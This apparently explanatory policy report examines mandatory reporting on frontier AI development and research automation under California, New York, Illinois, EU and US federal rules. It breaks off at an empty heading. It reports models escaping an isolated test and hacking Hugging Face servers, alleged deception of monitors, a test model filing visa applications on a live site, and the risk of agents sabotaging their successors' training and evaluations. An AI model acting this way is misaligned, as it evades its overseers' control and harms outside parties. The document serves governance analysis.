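# Mandatory reporting on frontier AI development and how regulators could set its thresholds

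## What reporting on AI development means and why automation raises the question

Mandatory reporting on frontier AI development legally requires the companies that train the most capable AI models to tell a government how they build them. Aviation, finance and healthcare have long had similar reporting duties. For AI, the idea took shape in 2023, and early proposals mostly covered how much computing power went into a model, what it could do and how the company had tested it. Since then, the companies have handed a good deal of their research to AI systems. A report on a finished model contains little about that, so newer proposals would also have companies report on how they do the research.

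### Models, agents and research

Frontier models are, roughly, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines them as highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks) that could pose severe risks to public safety. The definition uses "could" because nobody can reliably predict which models will turn out to have dangerous capabilities. The paper acknowledges that this definition is too loose for a statute, and suggests starting with models above some very large amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. This number is written as a power of ten, so 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. A company can estimate it before training begins, but the paper notes that better data and algorithms let a developer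 reach the same capability with less compute. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of general capability, though each law sets its own threshold.

An AI agent is a model that can take actions as well as answer questions. It can run code, use other software and work on a task for hours. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes how its own staff's use of AI has changed. Between 2023 and 2025, staff copied short snippets of code from a chatbot into a text editor. Later, agents wrote and edited whole files. Agents now run the code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

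Much of this happens through internal deployment, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. The internal system may differ considerably from the version that customers later get. Companies often run in-house "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and an internal research agent may have permission to change experimental code or launch training runs.

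Research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and engineering, including writing code, running experiments, reviewing work and choosing directions. Anthropic finds that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still falls well short of them in choosing goals. If that gap closed, AI systems could design and build their own successors with little or no human input, which is known as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic does not think it has reached that point, or that reaching it is inevitable.

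The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports that some observers see what companies now do as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as about as dramatic as the move from paper to spreadsheets. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found them divided too.

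### Doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what comes next

"How much of your research is automated?" is too coarse a question to ask a company. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, splits it into three questions.

Agents may do the work by writing research code, generating and filtering training data, or supplying the reward signal, the score that steers a model's behaviour during training. They may also review the work, both by watching other agents for harmful behaviour and by checking the quality of their plans and results. Finally, they may make decisions, which Pistillo and colleagues divide into direction-setting and authorization. Direction-setting is choosing the questions and experiments. Authorization is approving steps where a mistake would have serious consequences or be hard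 to reverse, such as a large training run, a deployment or a loosening of the controls on agents.

Companies are automating these functions at different rates. According to the public evidence that Pistillo and colleagues collected, companies have handed over nearly all of the work (agents wrote more than 90% of the code merged at Anthropic by November 2026) and are quickly handing over review, while people still make most of the consequential decisions. A company where agents write all the code and engineers read it closely has a different risk from one where other agents check it, even though the share of code written by AI is the same in both.

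Competition pushes companies to automate the remaining human steps. A process can only run as fast as its slowest stage, so each human step holds it back more as the other steps speed up. Suppose the human steps took a tenth of a project's original time. Even infinitely fast agents could then make the whole project at most ten times faster. Reducing the human part to a twentieth would raise that limit to twenty times. This rule is known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law, and it means that a company in a race gains most by removing the last human checks.

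Pistillo and colleagues worry about who, or what, would then control the research process. Developers cannot yet guarantee that a model will pursue the goals they intended. An agent with the wrong goals, working on AI research, could influence its successor's training and sabotage the tests that might have exposed the fault. The successor could then do the same with greater ability. Pistillo and colleagues argue that this could happen with automation well short of full recursive self-improvement, so their case for reporting does not depend on Good being right.

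It depends on agents having such goals and acting on them undetected, and how likely that is remains open. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) are more reserved in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, calling both the extent of automation and its ultimate effects uncertain. They point out that most of the existing data comes from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect what happens inside companies or show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety work. Even someone who holds the spreadsheet view therefore has a reason to want better information.

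### Four duties and two kinds of line

Debates about reporting often conflate four duties that a law might impose. Suppose a company plants faults in its own code to test its reviewers, and they miss half of them. A reporting duty requires the company to tell a government agency, which may keep the result secret. A publication duty requires it to make the result public. An audit duty requires it to let an outsider examine the records or repeat the test. A permission duty, or licensing, requires it to get official approval before taking some further step, such as training the next model.

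An objection to one of these often doesn't apply to the others. The risk of leaking trade secrets is a strong objection to publication and a weaker one to confidential reporting, though a government database can also leak. Delay is an objection to requiring permission. The worry that a company will describe itself too favourably applies to both reporting and publication, and the usual answer is an audit. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues separated these functions, proposing one mechanism for setting safety standards, another for giving regulators visibility through registration and reporting, and a third for securing compliance, with options ranging from voluntary certification to licences.

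Still, a reporting requirement can prepare the way for further rules. When the US government proposed one in 2024, lawyers at Freshfields expected it to cost established AI companies little but thought it could lay the foundation for export controls (*US Signals Expanded AI Export Regulations in Forthcoming Reporting Requirements*, 2024). A developer that dislikes limits may therefore have reason to resist even cheap, confidential reporting.

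These laws can use numbers in two ways. A coverage threshold decides which developers or models fall under the law, and the best-known example is 10^26 operations. A trigger level is the value of a reported measure that sets off a further step, such as an audit, a notice or a pause. A law could have a coverage threshold but no trigger level, in which case the agency would receive reports and nothing would follow automatically. A coverage threshold that is too low burdens some companies with needless paperwork, whereas a trigger level that is too low could stop harmless research. Pistillo and colleagues come close to proposing a trigger when they suggest that a lengthening delay between an alert about an agent and a human response could warn government of a problem, but they do not specify how many hours the delay would have to reach.

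### The first proposals and what became of them

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper with 24 authors, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and that regulators needed visibility into the development of frontier models. The United States acted on part of this on 30 October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security or public health.

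Companies had to report "on an ongoing basis" on their current and planned training and the security around it, and on who owned and held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they protected them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the Secretary set other conditions, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report as well. A cluster of that size would take about twelve days at full capacity to perform 10^26 operations.

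The order did not specify precisely what the reports must contain, as Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) observed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. They proposed what developers should report and who should receive it. Details of training runs, including upcoming ones, would go only to government because they are commercially sensitive. Risk assessments, incidents, near misses and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed reports. The scheme covered models, their harms and the company's risk management, but not the share of research that AI systems were doing.

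The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began with a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system, described in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would email BIS if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven more for any clarification. After a notice, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that in each of the next seven quarters. BIS would keep the answers confidential. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies crossed the thresholds, and that all the new respondents together would spend about 5,000 hours a year complying.

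The legal basis for the order and the rule was disputed. Both relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. BIS cited the act's power to collect information for studies of the industrial base, and argued that the military would need safe and reliable AI models. A brief from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, called important parts of the order an overreach, arguing that earlier presidents had used the act for tangible supply and production crises. BIS's case looks stronger for a survey of who is building what than for ongoing safety oversight. A statute written for AI reporting would avoid this dispute.

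The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) was still a proposed rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind it on 20 January 2025. The federal approach since then has been largely voluntary. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to certain new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as stopping short of licensing or required preclearance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the risk management framework from NIST, the federal standards institute, outlasted the change of president because it was a standard rather than an executive order, while the 2023 order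 lasted less than fifteen months.

### A model that builds its successor before anyone outside sees it

The 2023 order tied its reporting duty to training. Many product rules apply only at the moment of sale, which for AI can leave a long gap. Suppose a law requires a safety report on each model when the developer releases it. In January a company finishes model A and starts using copies of it in-house as research agents. By March, copies of A are writing most of the training code for the next model, B, and filtering its data, while other copies review the code. In June the company starts the main training run for B, and in September it releases B without ever having released A.

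For those eight months the law requires nothing. The September report covers B, its test results and its safeguards, and A comes into it only if the company chooses to mention it. A US Senate bill of 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has much the same hole: on Kwon and Casper's reading, its enforcement provisions apply only to systems released externally. (California, New York and the European Union have rules that reach some internal use.)

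OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, according to Stix, Pistillo and colleagues in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). They expect companies to keep more systems in-house, because automating the work of their own scarce researchers may become more valuable than selling access, and because a public release also helps competitors.

The Commerce proposal would have closed part of the gap. If both runs exceeded 10^26 operations, the company would have had to notify BIS of each, and of B's up to six months ahead. But the listed topics did not include whether people or AI systems had done the research. BIS could perhaps have asked about this under a catch-all for "other information" about safety, but only if it had known to ask. Requiring reports at training instead of release therefore fixes the timing but leaves open what the reports should cover. A also changes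 between reports, since a company can retrain and reconnect an internal system continuously without marking the change with a new version. And outside users, researchers and journalists don't see an internal system. Kwon and Casper call the result circular, because oversight needs information that only oversight could compel.

There are three main positions on what to do about this. The first is to develop voluntary measurements of research automation and hold off on mandates until the measurements are good enough. The second, which Pistillo and colleagues take, is to require disclosure to government under a common standard, without limiting the research itself. The third is to use reports to trigger limits, so that a high enough reading leads to an audit or even a pause. Their supporters disagree on five questions: which developers should have to report, whether anyone can measure automation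 well enough to base a law on it, where to set trigger levels, how much human involvement to require, and who should check the companies' reports.

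## What frontier developers must report under current law

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union each have a law requiring frontier developers to report to a public authority, though the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. All four go further than the release-day rule in the example of models A and B, because they cover some of what a company does with a model it keeps in-house. They require reports on catastrophic risks and serious incidents, but none requires a company to measure how much of its research is done by AI systems.

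### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

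Nearly every duty refers to "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

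A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages these risks. The required topics include the security of unreleased model weights, the review that precedes extensive in-house use of a model, and the risk that an internal model will get around oversight. The company decides what the framework contains but must follow it. It must also review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Because the company's promises are enforceable, it has a reason to promise little.

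Developers must provide a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must list basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and explain the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. "Deploy" means to make a model available to a third party, so model A, which never left the company, would not need a transparency report.

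A different requirement would apply to Model A. Every three months, a large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. In the example, the office might receive two summaries covering A before B's release in September. But the company can propose another reasonable schedule, and it both designs the assessment and writes the summary. The word "any" also makes it unclear what a company must submit for a quarter in which it assessed nothing.

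Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: death or injury from unauthorized access to model weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Developers must report this even if no one is harmed, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

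The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to file or publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or that makes a materially misleading statement about the risks. For a company at the revenue threshold for large developers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Frontier developers below the threshold must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

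*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy, because legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. The law lets companies design their own risk management and relies on government to verify their claims, but it gives the Office of Emergency Services few means of doing so. The office must review incident reports, but it has no express power to demand the full assessment behind a summary or to question the company, which the 2024 federal proposal would have allowed.

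### New York and Illinois

Both states based their laws on California's text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template, with the same definitions and thresholds.

New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and then replaced it with a version much closer to SB 53. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), cuts the time for reporting an incident to 72 hours. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any departure from the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them and pay a share of the office's costs. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.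 The office may consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, a power that California's agency lacks. The codified text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) confirms the starting date of 1 January 2027.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. According to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), no other US jurisdiction required AI companies to have their safety practices independently audited. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same 72-hour deadline and penalties as New York's law, and requires reports to go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026), the act starts on the same date as New York's law. The framework and annual audit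 requirements do not apply until 2028.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American states' laws. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

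Much of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Signatories, including OpenAI, send the AI Office a safety framework and, before putting a model on the EU market, a report on that model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the Code's incident deadlines vary with severity. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The company must then send updates until it resolves the incident, and a final report afterwards.

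### The federal position in the United States

No federal law imposes a general reporting duty on frontier developers. In September 2026 the broadcaster CNA listed the general rules that might apply. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. State laws require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its products are. A company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if no outsider suffers harm.

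Executive Order 14409 asks only for early access to certain new models, which tells officials little about how the company built them.

The White House took a firmer tone in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the president's new AI task force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, before a process for doing so existed. Some days later, the task force put an official in charge of designing one, and the next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

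A future federal statute could also override the state laws, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. OpenAI has proposed a national framework that, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), covers preemption in far more detail than measurement methods or threshold definitions. Preemption would require an act of Congress, which Rob Wiblin thinks is unlikely in the near future (*California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*).

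| Regime | Who | What | When | To whom | Public or confidential | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Framework, transparency report, internal-use risk summaries, incidents | Framework: yearly review. Transparency report: at release. Summaries: every 3 months. Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Company website; Office of Emergency Services | Framework and transparency report public, with redactions; the rest confidential | $1 million per violation |
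| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, plus an ownership statement | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. Ownership statement: every 2 years. Otherwise as in California | Company website; new office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | As in California | As in New York, plus an annual independent audit | Incidents: as in New York. Ownership statement: yearly. Audit report: within 30 days of receipt | Company website; emergency management agency and attorney general | As in California; audit report public, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
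| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10^25 operations | Notification, framework, model report, serious incidents | Notification: 2 weeks. Model report: before market entry. Incidents: 2 to 15 days under the Code | European Commission and its AI Office | Mostly confidential; public summaries where needed to address risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
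| US federal, Executive Order 14409 | Developers of certain new models | Access to the model, on request | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Federal government | No report required | None |

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. The models escaped and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that one of the models had not been released, so rules tied to release tend to miss this kind of event.

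SB 53 didn't cover the incident either. California officials said it fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organization GovAI. Under the law's definition, an autonomous cyberattack can count as a catastrophic risk, but the company must report it as harm only if the result is on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Loss of control counts only if someone dies or is hurt.

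The deception clause comes closer. It applies only if the models deceived OpenAI as well as escaping, and did so in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Both points are arguable. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that its models try to deceive the systems monitoring them. But CBS News and the Associated Press describe claims for public nuisance and unfair competition, and neither mentions a missed report under SB 53. California could thus sue over an incident that, as its own officials read the law, OpenAI had no duty to report to the state. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found.

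OpenAI notified the EU authorities. It may not have been legally required to, but the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the event better than anything on California's list. GovAI considers the European rules incomplete too, because they don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. GovAI thinks OpenAI's own inquiry produced useful findings, but the inquiry was voluntary and its limited scope left important questions open.

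GovAI complains more broadly that the public has learned of recent incidents from outside researchers, victims, government testers and the companies' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. Fischer and Presta (2026) likewise observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report after such events. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents.

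GovAI would start by widening the definition to include near misses, and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused real-world harm but did not. Anthropic's visa applications would probably qualify, since the department processed none of them. GovAI also proposes independent investigations of serious cases, for which developers would have to preserve specified data. Better attribution would show whose agent caused an incident, which a victim may be unable to tell. Developers would also have to plan fixes, and someone would check that they carried them out.

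Agents that run for hours may often slightly exceed their permissions, and almost any such breach could have caused harm under some circumstances. If developers had to report every case, a small state office would struggle to find the few that mattered. A workable definition probably needs a further test, such as whether the agent reached a system outside the company or disabled a safeguard.

### Deadlines and reporting intervals

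California is considering requiring developers to report more kinds of incidents, and to report them sooner. In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways of extending incident reports to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, published in November, also recommends cutting the time for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, CalMatters reports. The recommendations are addressed to the legislature, which returns on 7 December.

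The shorter deadline alone would have made no difference in the Hugging Face case, because no deadline applied. Where a duty exists, fifteen days is a long time to wait for a report if an agent is still active on outside systems. Speed matters most when someone else can act on the warning, such as another developer running a similar test or a victim who does not yet know of the breach.

A report written in 48 hours will also contain less information. The company may know that an agent reached an outside server but not how, or whether it had done so before. The European Code deals with this by requiring follow-up reports. All three state laws allow but do not require a developer to amend its first report, so a hurried account could remain the official one. If California adopts the shorter deadline, it has good reason to also require a fuller second report.

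When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. California's starts when the company discovers the incident. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment. A deadline that runs from discovery gives a company more time if it misses such signs, and a company with weak monitoring has less to report. New York and Illinois reduce this problem a little by starting the deadline once a developer has learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if it hasn't formally concluded that one did, but someone still has to notice those facts.

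Regular summaries are due on a schedule, whether or not anything has happened. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that they may become a formality, with companies filing data that improves nobody's understanding. Three months may also be too long between summaries. Wiblin cites evidence that full recursive self-improvement could become possible by the summer of 2027. That forecast is contested, but if it is right, a developer filing quarterly would submit only two or three more summaries before then.

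A law can address both worries by requiring reports at fixed intervals and whenever there is a material change. New York and Illinois already do this for developers' ownership statements, but neither state does it for internal use. A developer that let AI agents take over the review of its training code the day after filing a summary could wait until the next summary to report the change, and might not report it even then.

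### What confidentiality protects and what it hides

All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. California's legislature explained that these documents could contain information that threatens public safety or compromises the response to an incident. An account of how an agent escaped may describe a weakness that other companies have not yet fixed, and a summary of internal use may reveal to competitors what an unreleased model can do. Developers may also report more frankly if their reports stay private. GovAI also suggests trying "safe harbor" arrangements to give developers an incentive to report early and candidly.

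The public will get only an annual report of anonymized and combined information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Outsiders therefore cannot compare a company's account with what victims, employees or independent researchers saw. Because so few companies are above the 10^26 threshold, a description detailed enough to be useful will often identify the developer, and a cautious agency may publish very little.

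To protect trade secrets, security or public safety, a developer may redact the documents it must publish, provided that it describes what it removed and why, and keeps the full text for five years. SB 53 does not require it to send that full text to the state, and in Illinois even the regulators' copy of the audit report is redacted, so officials may see no more than the public does. Under California's November report, licensed verification organizations would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

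The alternative is to require two versions of each report, a complete one for the regulator and a shorter one for the public. Kolt and colleagues proposed something similar in 2024 when they sorted information by who should receive it. For an escape like the one in July, the full version could contain the agent's logs and the flaw it exploited. The public version would give the date, the kind of system affected, whether the model was in internal use and what the company has changed since. The regulator could check the public version against the full one. Developers could still leave trade secrets out of the public version, but they could no longer withhold them from the regulator.

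The regulator's full copy could still leak, even if the law limits access to staff who need it, as SB 53 does. Company lawyers may also write the full version more guardedly if they know a public one will follow. Fixed fields would help, because a date or a yes-or-no answer is harder to slant than a narrative.

### Whether any law covers research automation

The state laws' provisions on internal use come closest to covering AI development itself. Suppose agents write and review nearly all of a developer's training code. The developer might discuss this in its quarterly summary if it considered it a source of catastrophic risk. If it judged the risk to be low, it could report that conclusion and leave out the share of work done by agents, the amount of human review, and who approved the next training run. The incident rules don't require these details either, because handing research to agents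 is not an incident.

The EU Code of Practice goes somewhat further. Companies that chose to sign it must report on each model when it is about to go on the market, and describe how they have used it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The Code sets no measure for that use. A company that kept model A in-house and released model B would owe no such report on A, although its report on B must explain in general terms how it developed B.

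New York and California could close part of the gap. New York's new office might use its power to consider further reporting requirements, though a developer could dispute whether that power covers how it organizes its research. California's November report recommends making developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state could track that figure over time, but computing power relates mainly to the work that agents do. The state would not learn from it who reviews that work or who decides what comes next.

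## The case for voluntary measurement before mandates

People who would delay mandates mostly accept that automated research matters. They doubt that officials yet know enough to write good rules for it, and want measurement to come first.

### Dean Ball's argument

Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, set out this view in February 2026 in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, and the company's researchers had used early versions of the model to debug its own training run. Ball thought automated AI research would be significant even on a cautious forecast, because it might cut the time between new models from three or four months to one or two. The forecast at the other extreme was superintelligence within a couple of years of automated research starting in earnest. He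 expected something between the two.

He nonetheless opposed government standards for safety, security or testing at that point. He doubted that officials could design any of them well, and thought that trying would probably make companies' practices worse. He also expected advanced AI to change which standards were technically possible and which were desirable. He wrote that trusting the companies with the details was "the best option on the table".

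Ball objects much less to rules that make companies disclose what they do than to rules about how they should work. According to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, he makes an exception for transparency requirements because they help in almost any future. In the essay, he treats SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules as partly a strength. He argues that its weakness is that nobody checks whether companies follow the frameworks they publish, as if Walmart had to publish its income but no auditor ever looked at the books. Within a day of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and no trusted body existed to settle the dispute.

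Ball proposes that private expert organizations verify companies' claims, with federal agencies overseeing the organizations. These organizations could also brief the government on what automated research means for jobs, competition and national security. This might not need a new law, since an insurer could agree to cover some of a developer's legal liabilities only if the developer passed verification. Less voluntary schemes have since adopted the idea. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that two of the three main frontier AI bills in Congress rely on independent verification organizations.

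Ball concedes that verification could cost too much for new companies, that the industry could capture its verifiers, and that the process could become box-ticking. He also discloses that he holds a small stake in an AI insurance startup he advises.

He has since joined OpenAI. Writing in a personal capacity in *Iron Makes Iron* (Hyperdimensional, November 2026), he supported laws to keep humans in actual control of AI development but warned against policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a sickness. So he now accepts a mandate on one narrow point. Officials enforcing such a law would need to know who was in control, which is hard to establish without information from inside the company.

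### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced this bill at the end of August 2026. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Whitesides's office calls it a response to Pacing the Frontier, a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

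The House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) builds on testing that companies already accept. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, examine models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Under the bill, NIST could not sign another such agreement unless the developer promised to disclose, on request, the extent to which AI systems had carried out or assisted the research behind the model. NIST could ask for any metric the developer already keeps in the ordinary course of business, as well as an estimate of how much AI was used without human review and the method behind that estimate. Each evaluation would have to test whether the model can do AI research on its own, and NIST would track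 the trend.

The legal duty therefore falls on NIST. A developer that dislikes the clause can decline to be tested, and the agency then also loses the test results. In *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (2026), Rep. Pat Harrigan's office presents it as a merit that the bill creates no new mandates and keeps participation voluntary.

In the earlier example, a company used model A in-house to build model B. When it submitted B for testing, NIST could ask how much of B's development A had done and how much of that work no person had reviewed. The answer would fill a gap in the state laws, but it would come shortly before B's release, months after A had taken over the work. A company whose testing agreement predates the act might not have to answer at all, because the bill restricts only the agreements that NIST enters into.

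### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its text at length. Each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking other systems;
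- an internal team that makes sure these controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the Accord has no penalties or enforcement mechanism. The Accord also leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. Trump called it "morally binding", while House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a statement of principles. California might still be able to enforce some of it indirectly, because a large developer that copied the Accord's promises into its SB 53 framework would have to keep them.

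The Accord does little so far to measure research automation. The auditors report to the company's own board, and none of the four commitments covers reports to government or the share of research that AI systems do. The signatories did write that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that the administration and the companies added on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees will "aim to" meet by then. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it much harder to tell what the auditor was able to see.

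### Whether slow institutions buy time

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on human and organizational change than on progress in capabilities. For example, a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, however quickly AI discovers it. They also say that the most neglected defence against AI risks is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm.

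This strengthens the case for waiting. If effects arrive slowly, governments have more time to learn what to measure before they legislate, and if resilience matters most, regulating AI companies' research methods is a less urgent political priority. Kapoor and colleagues also want better measurement of progress towards recursive self-improvement. They argue that most existing tests use tasks whose results are easy to check, and they plan regular tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research. In the first round, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers, but Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and will repeat the tests with newer models.

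However, this argument doesn't address the risk that worries Pistillo and colleagues. The delays that Kapoor and colleagues describe occur mostly when hospitals, courts and employers adopt AI, but an agent could sabotage its successor's training inside an AI company before any of them adopt it. Kapoor and colleagues also want early warning, and they don't argue that companies should be free to withhold their data. Outside tests of a model can't establish how much of its developer's research the model is doing.

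### Too little knowledge, and rules that are hard to undo

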